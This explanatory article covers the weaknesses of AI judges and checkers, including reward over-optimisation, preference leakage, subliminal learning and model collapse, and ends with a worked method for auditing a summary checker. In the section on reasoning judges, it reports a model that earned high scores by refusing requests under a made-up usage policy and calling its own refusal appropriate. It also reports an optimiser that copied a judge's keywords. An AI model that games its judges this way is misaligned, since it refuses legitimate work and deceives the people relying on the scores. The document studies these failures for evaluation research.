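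The gold score itself came from a model, and the language models were all from the GPT-3 series, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each repetition helps less. Combining several reward models also reduces the problem without eliminating it, as one would expect if they share errors.

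### Training against a judge that reasons

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better judge would solve the problem, using a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score. The researchers then trained language models to earn high scores from these judges.

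Judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern in which the judge's scores rose while the gold standard's fell. With reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores rose too. But when the researchers read the answers of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to get high scores by refusing the request. It claimed that the request violated a usage policy, which it made up to fit the request, and then added an assessment that called the refusal appropriate.

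The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. Under GPT-4.1's judging, this small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2 and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. This happened even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule against such manipulation to the judges' instructions, because they had seen similar outputs in early trials.

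An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted any of this. On a fixed set of answers, the trained judges with and without reasoning differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard than they did in training. A fixed set contains only answers that existed when it was collected, while training pushes the model towards new answers that the judge overrates. A second model judge may overrate the same answers, so at least some of the checking has to come from people who read the outputs or from tests with known results.

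*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar search by an automatic optimiser for agents. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the optimiser found that copying them was an easier way to raise the score than doing the task precisely. The developers tried to repair a judge of code quality by comparing it with expert labels for 54 code repositories. Several rounds of stricter definitions and extra instructions achieved little. The only clear improvement came when they made the judge write its reasons before its score rather than afterwards, when the reasons could no longer affect it. Exact agreement with the experts rose by 9.3 percentage points, or five repositories, but only to 52%.

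### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit to a faulty reward. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

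Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose that told the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. With the help of Codex, its programming agent, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. (OpenAI's account doesn't say whether a language model calculated this reward.)

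The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, training doesn't confine a habit to the situation in which it was rewarded. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples in later training. If rewarded outputs that contain a tic are among those examples, the model then produces the tic more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

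In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

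The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is correlational, and it comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. Still, the case shows why a checker that reads one answer at a time can miss such a problem. A single goblin in a metaphor is not an error, so the checker would be right to pass each answer. OpenAI found the habit by counting words across many answers and comparing versions of the model. A tendency to overstate the evidence would be harder to find this way, because it has no single word to count.

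### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, then have a model related to the stronger one judge the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this inflates the scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies in pairs.

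The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher is the judge. If the teacher gives its student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure exceeds that average by (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The score is the average of this excess across the two students in a pair.

| Teachers and judges | Students based on Mistral-7B | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B |
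|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have such similar preferences that each rates the other's student about as highly as its own, in which case a score near zero doesn't mean that either is unbiased.

Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and to 2.8% when it was from an older series. Leakage also depended on the training method. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between two answers instead of writing them. In mixed training sets, leakage rose with the share of the teacher's answers, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

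The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so this is different from a judge recognising its own text. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left some trace. Part of it is style, because rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a repeat of the test with a newer Gemini judge.

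The leakage score compares two judges with each other, so it can't show which of them is right. To test that, the researchers used pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, and neither did rewriting the answers, although rewriting had affected the leakage score. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. These models are now old, but the practice is still common, and few companies disclose which models wrote their training data.

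### Preferences that pass through numbers

Style is visible in the text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model, told that it loves cats, continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards every output that contains anything else, and a student model trains on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

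Cloud and colleagues found that this required the teacher and the student to start from the same base model, with the same weights. Their theoretical explanation is that training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a similar direction to the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one proposed mechanism, in which a model can't change the probabilities of some tokens independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087", and training on texts with many 087s may in turn make the model favour owls.

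Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is and whether the condition always holds. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. The effect appeared when they trained students with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the context. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% without them. The rate before training was 9%.

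Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters. They also found far weaker transfer between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the typical increase among these was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a different base model made no difference in its set-up. A shared base model therefore seems to make transfer much more likely in the number experiments, but transfer can still happen without one.

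Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and they don't show that false beliefs spread in the same way, but they do show a limit of filtering. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the small model. No single sequence contains anything a filter could detect, so a developer who wants to avoid the effect has to record which model produced the data.

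### Training on models' output for many generations

Much of the text that models write ends up on the web, where developers collect training data without checking who or what wrote it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of models is trained on the output of the last. They call the result model collapse. First the model loses rare content, and later its output becomes narrow and little like the original data.

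Sampling alone can cause this. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 sentences and a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn it. Even if every generation perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the fact has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Facts that appear once or hardly ever are at greatest risk, and models also hallucinate about them most.

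In one experiment, researchers trained a small model (125 million parameters) on encyclopedia articles, then trained each new generation on the output of the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, though its dates were already muddled. The ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made the later models worse. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

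Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data doesn't normally replace the old. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

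A simple statistical model shows why. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, each adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations there is ten times as much as after one. If the data accumulates, generation i has i times as much data to learn from, most of it older, and adds only 1/i² as much error. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Having more data isn't enough in itself. If the training set grows at the same rate but consists only of the latest model's output, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 2.9 after ten generations and grows without limit.

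The reply has limits, since models that generated images of faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data, losing details such as glasses. The children's stories used as real data had also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), later theoretical work found that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions, and that biased selection of the data can speed it up. A filter that prefers one style of answer introduces this kind of bias, so it still needs testing even when the original data is kept.

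### Where model feedback reduced hallucination

Several studies from 2026 used models' verdicts in training and got fewer hallucinations, mostly by giving the checker something to consult. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) used a language model as the checker, comparing answers with key facts from a known correct answer. In tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary training on the task made answers more similar to the reference texts but increased hallucination. Adding the checker's feedback gave the lowest hallucination rate of the methods tested, without making the answers worse.

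In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used source documents instead of correct answers. One model plays three roles. It answers a question from the documents, splits its answer into small question-and-answer pairs, and then answers those small questions again from the documents without seeing its first answer. The reward is 0 if every pair of answers matches and −1 otherwise. The method substantially reduced hallucination in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It resembles the factored version of Chain-of-Verification, except that the result of the check changes the model's weights.

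The all-or-nothing reward may also encourage short answers, because each extra claim risks a penalty. Anyone who uses such a reward should also measure how much correct information the answers contain.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues computed a training reward from a model's internal states. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label claims written by Gemma 3 12B as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict these labels from Gemma's internal states, and others to score its attempts to retract or correct a claim. Those scores became the reward, at about a ninetieth of the cost of asking Gemini each time. During training, the researchers ran the classifiers on the original model's states, because the model being trained could otherwise have learned to change its states instead of its claims.

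The complete system reduced hallucination by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections as the model wrote contributed 35 points by improving the text that followed, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. A developer who kept the trained model but switched off the monitoring would lose most of the benefit.

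Training can help even when a model checks its answers without outside evidence. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to draft an answer, ask themselves a related question, compare the two answers and then decide whether to answer or abstain. Hallucination fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, depending on the model and the test, while the amount of correct information the models recalled fell by between 0.4% and 5.7%. Like other consistency checks, this one misses errors that the model repeats in both answers.

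## How to build a check and prove that it works

Suppose a company has a language model write 10,000 summaries of technical reports. Each condenses one report and cites five other works. The company can't have people read every summary, so it wants to release most of them automatically and show that few of those contain errors. The company's figures below are made up, but the test results come from published studies.

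### Use ordinary programs where possible

A program that looks up references doesn't share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the text, and running it on 50,000 references costs very little. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) recommends comparing each reference with an index of real publications instead of asking a model whether it exists. A developer can also run generated code against tests, compare the numbers in a text with those in its source, or run a formal proof through a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. But a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the user wanted, and tests cover only the cases that someone wrote.

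Even looking up references is harder than it sounds. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tried five tools on 104 references that people had verified by hand:

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart on this set. This may be because it expects papers in one conference format. If 1% of the company's 50,000 references were bad, RefChecker, at its rates on this set, would catch about 485 of the 500 bad ones but also flag about 25,000 real ones.

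Some false alarms came from incomplete databases, and others from the difficulty of extracting references from PDFs. The company can avoid the second problem by having the author model output the title, authors, year and DOI as separate fields. It can also require more than one mismatch before it treats a reference as invented, because a real reference with a typing error usually has only one. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in conference papers found several wrong details in each.

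If too many flags remain, a lightweight classifier can rank them for review. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and trained a classifier using only the text of the references. Given one invented and one verified citation from a model whose citations it had not been trained on, the classifier would rank the invented one as more suspect about 83% of the time.

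Numbers need similar care. Singh and Pawar let their gates accept differences of up to 2%, because an agent may round $71.2 billion to $71 billion. A real error smaller than that would also pass. Their program also failed to recognise about 3% of the planted figures because the units differed, such as 71,200 in the log and $71.2 billion in the text. The company should match numbers as soon as the first model has written them, as in Singh and Pawar's chain.

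Looking up a citation won't reveal that a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) notes that detecting this often requires the full text, so a model or a person needs to do it.

### What retrieval gains and where search adds errors

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and putting them in the model's context before it answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much two models gain from it on a set of factual questions:

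| Material in the context | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% correct | 44.6% correct |
| Half of the relevant material | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All of it | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Irrelevant material | 20.0% | 20.4% |

The right documents greatly improve a model's answers, but irrelevant ones make the answers worse than they would be with no documents. A developer therefore needs to test how often the search finds the right document, separately from how well the model uses it.

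Models with search can also invent the web links they cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten such systems gave as sources. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no record of it. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of links were invented. The pooled rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But there were only two deep research agents, and their rates differed widely. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the systems with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing links it has opened, though they can't confirm this from outside.

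The company can impose that limit itself by requiring the author model to cite retrieved documents by their number in a list. A program can then reject any number that isn't on the list.

A link checker is the next best check. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, which doesn't fit with only 0.6% being dead, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the test. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current ones may differ. A working link, like a real reference, may still not support the claim it is cited for.

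### Give the checker the source, but not the author's reasoning

Kumar and colleagues describe a typical error that a checker can't find without the source. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the retrieved passages didn't include the cost. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it was given only this answer, but when it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

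In one test, three judges checked 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The judges were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it. A company on a limited budget should therefore spend money on getting the source to the judge before it pays for a better model.

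More context is not always better, as their results for news summaries show (the miss rate in the last row follows from their other figures):

| What the judge received | Wrong sentences missed | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 7% | 80% |
| The summary and the article | 16% | 31% |
| The summary, the article and a good reference summary | 7% | 70% |
| The summary and the reference summary | 5% | 85% |

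A reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. The judge tends to mark a true sentence as unsupported if the reference leaves out that information. Reference answers did help with questions that have a single right answer.

Even with the article, a false alarm rate of 31% per sentence means that 84% of correct five-sentence summaries would have at least one sentence flagged, if false alarms were independent (1 − 0.69⁵). In another of their tests, false alarms fell most when the prompt stated exactly what the text had to do. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer.

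The checker doesn't need the whole report either. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source. That could matter for long reports, because providing the full document hardly helped with summaries of long documents (0.700 compared with 0.689). Attaching the wrong document is worse than attaching a long one, since a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

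Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. No person audited how their software scored the judges' free-text complaints. The missing audit affects the summary results but not the claim test, which used existing human labels.

The company shouldn't send a checker's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer unless the checker had the material it needed. In one experiment, a model met 84% of the requirements in its first answers. When it revised them in response to complaints from a checker that hadn't seen the instructions, that share fell to 70%. When it was told to revise without any complaints, the share rose to 87%.

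The evidence for withholding the author's reasoning is less direct. It comes from the earlier experiments in which models corrected more facts without seeing their draft, and in which they gave right answers despite errors in their reasoning. The checker should therefore get the finished summary and its sources, without the author's notes on why it is right. The checker does need the reasoning when the reasoning is itself the product, as in a mathematical proof.

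### Compare checkers on the author's own errors

The company now draws 500 summaries at random, after the mechanical tests, and has people compare them with their sources. They find that 50 are wrong. It then runs two candidate checkers on the same 500:

| | Wrong summaries missed | Correct summaries flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 30 of 50 | 9 of 450 | 92.2% |
| Checker B | 10 of 50 | 45 of 450 | 89.0% |
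| No check (pass everything) | 50 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 90.0% |

At these rates, checker B would miss only 200 of the 1,000 wrong summaries in the full set, while A would miss 600. People would have to read 1,700 flagged summaries with B, compared with 580 with A. The company may well consider it worthwhile to read 1,120 more summaries to catch 400 more errors, even though B's accuracy is lower than A's and lower than that of having no check at all.

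Because the author model wrote all 500 summaries, the miss rates already include any errors that it shares with the checker. To find out how much these shared errors raise the miss rates, the company can plant errors of the same kinds in correct summaries. If B misses 5% of the planted errors but 20% of the author model's, it probably shares some of the author model's mistakes, although those mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

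The company can use the same table of verdicts to see whether using both checkers would help. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6 of the 50 errors (30 × 10/50). If A misses all 10 of the errors that B misses, adding A to B catches nothing new. For a larger panel, the company can put the verdicts into the formula for effective votes that Kohli used.

### Audit a random sample of what passes

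The company chooses B, which passes about 8,300 summaries. A sample of 50, with ten misses, is small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. A more direct test is to have people read a random sample of the summaries that passed.

If a share p of the passed summaries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound for a sample without errors is 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean summaries. When the auditors do find errors, the bound rises:

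| Errors found in 300 | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong summaries among 8,300, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 80 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 130 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 210 |
| 7 | 4.3% | about 360 |

With B's rates, about 2.4% of the passed summaries are wrong, so the auditors would probably find around seven errors. The company could then claim an error rate of at most 4.3%. If it had promised its customers 1%, it would need a stricter rule for releasing summaries.

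The sample has to be random, so nobody may replace a difficult summary with an easier one. An overall bound doesn't apply to each subject separately. In Rao and colleagues' data, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare. If only 30 of the audited summaries are about healthcare and none has an error, the upper bound for healthcare is still 9.5%.

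### Correct the checker's scores with human labels

The company may also want to know how good the author model is overall, for instance to compare it with a cheaper one. Checker B passes 83% of the 9,500 unlabelled summaries, but B's own errors distort that figure, as they did for the automatic graders described earlier. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses the labelled summaries to correct for this:

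estimate = checker's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − checker's verdict) on the labelled items

A verdict of "correct" or "passed" counts as 1, and a verdict of "wrong" or "flagged" counts as 0. In the labelled sample, people judged 90% to be correct and B passed 83%, so the correction is 7 points and the estimate is 83% + 7 points = 90%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the checker is poor, but it isn't always precise. In this example its standard error is 1.5 points, slightly worse than the 1.3 points from the 500 human labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human one. The best weights here are about 0.42 and 0.58, and they reduce the standard error to 1.1 points, about what the company would get from 710 human labels alone.

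Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much such methods can gain. If ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human labels, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many unlabelled items the checker scores. They also showed that ρ² is at most one half when the checker agrees with the labels no more often than the author model is right (and at least half the time). The maximum gain is then a factor of 2, so the company can save at most half of the labels. Roughly speaking, such a checker makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers for it to find. B is in this position, since it agrees with the labels 89% of the time and the author model is right 90% of the time.

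In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with binary verdicts, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. When checking is much easier than writing, a checker can make half as many mistakes as the author model, and the gain could then in principle reach 4. The limit also applies only to estimating an average. B still finds 800 wrong summaries that the company would otherwise have to look for by hand.

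These labels are still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by up to 10 points and understate another's by as much. If the agreement rate is all we know, we can rely on the judge to rank two models only when their true scores differ by more than 20 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead includes the judge's hit and false alarm rates in the estimate, and allows them to differ between parts of the material.

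### Decide what goes to a person

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe how to set a rule for releasing outputs. A cheap judge first compares two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger judge takes over, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains and the case can go to a person. They set the thresholds with about 500 human labels.

The judges' own confidence estimates were much too high, even GPT-4's. Jung and colleagues measured confidence more accurately by running the judge several times, each time with different examples of human preferences in the prompt, and averaging the results. On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the combined system judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, as designed. Choosing the lowest confidence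 threshold at which GPT-4 had met the target on the labelled cases met it in only 54% of trials, because this method left no margin for chance.

The company can use the same procedure for the summaries that B passes. Suppose it wants an upper bound of at most 2% on the error rate. It sorts the 415 labelled summaries that B passed by confidence and lowers the threshold step by step:

| Confidence threshold | Labelled summaries above it | Errors among them | 95% upper bound |
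|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 380 | 4 | 2.4% |

It stops at 0.95. About 6,000 of the 10,000 summaries can then go out automatically, and people have to read the other 4,000. The bound may be slightly optimistic because the company also used these labels to choose B, so the company should audit 300 of the released summaries as before.

A person should review some cases however confident the checker is, such as summaries that could affect a patient's treatment and those for which the checker gave no verdict. Disagreement between checkers is another good reason to ask a person. Even unanimous agreement is a weak reason to skip human review, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about one in eleven of the items on which they all agreed. A confidence threshold also fails to catch errors that the judge makes confidently. Jung and colleagues measured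 agreement with human preferences, not whether the judgements were true. People agreed less about the cases that the system declined (82%) than about those it judged (90%), so the company should expect its reviewers to find the escalated cases hard.

### Test the reviewers too

In the example, about 980 of the 4,000 summaries that go to people are wrong. If the reviewers miss 20% of those, about 196 wrong summaries will be released, compared with about 20 among the 6,000 released automatically. Human review would then be the largest source of released errors.

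Missed errors also affect the audit. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 summaries gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2% instead of 1%. The company can estimate how much the auditors miss by mixing summaries with known errors into their work. It can also have two auditors read some of the same summaries independently, but they may both overlook the same error.

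A checker can make reviewers less careful, because someone who sees that a summary has passed may only skim it. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT removed many of its invented bugs but less often added bugs that it had missed. The company can reduce this risk by hiding the checker's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. The review then takes longer, because the reviewer starts without the complaint and quoted passage that would show them where to look. As a compromise, the company could show the complaints on flagged summaries, but mix the low-confidence passes with unchecked summaries and leave both unlabelled.

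### Repeat the test when something changes

These figures apply only to one author model, one checker, one set of instructions and one kind of source. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between the models it judges, so a new author model needs new labels. Jung and colleagues found that their thresholds still met the target more than 90% of the time when the labelled answers came from different models than the test answers. But they tested preferences between chatbot answers, so the company can't assume the result holds for factual errors in summaries.

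Keeping a fixed set of labelled summaries helps the company detect changes in the checker, which can happen without notice if a provider updates the model or has a server fault. But the fixed set contains only the old author model's errors, so the company also needs a fresh random sample whenever it changes the author model, the prompt or the search system.

Between full tests, several signs suggest that a check is failing:

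- The checker's verdicts hardly change when someone removes the source or attaches a different one, which suggests that it isn't using the source.
- The share of flagged summaries suddenly rises or falls although nobody has changed the author model or the kind of report.
- Planted errors get through more often than they did in the original test.
- The checker more often fails to reach a verdict.
- The checker's scores improve from month to month, but the human audits don't.
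- Most of the errors that auditors find are of one kind, such as real papers cited for claims they don't make.
- Reviewers almost never overturn a verdict, or take only a few seconds over each summary.

If any of these appear, the company should stop the automatic releases until people have labelled a new sample.
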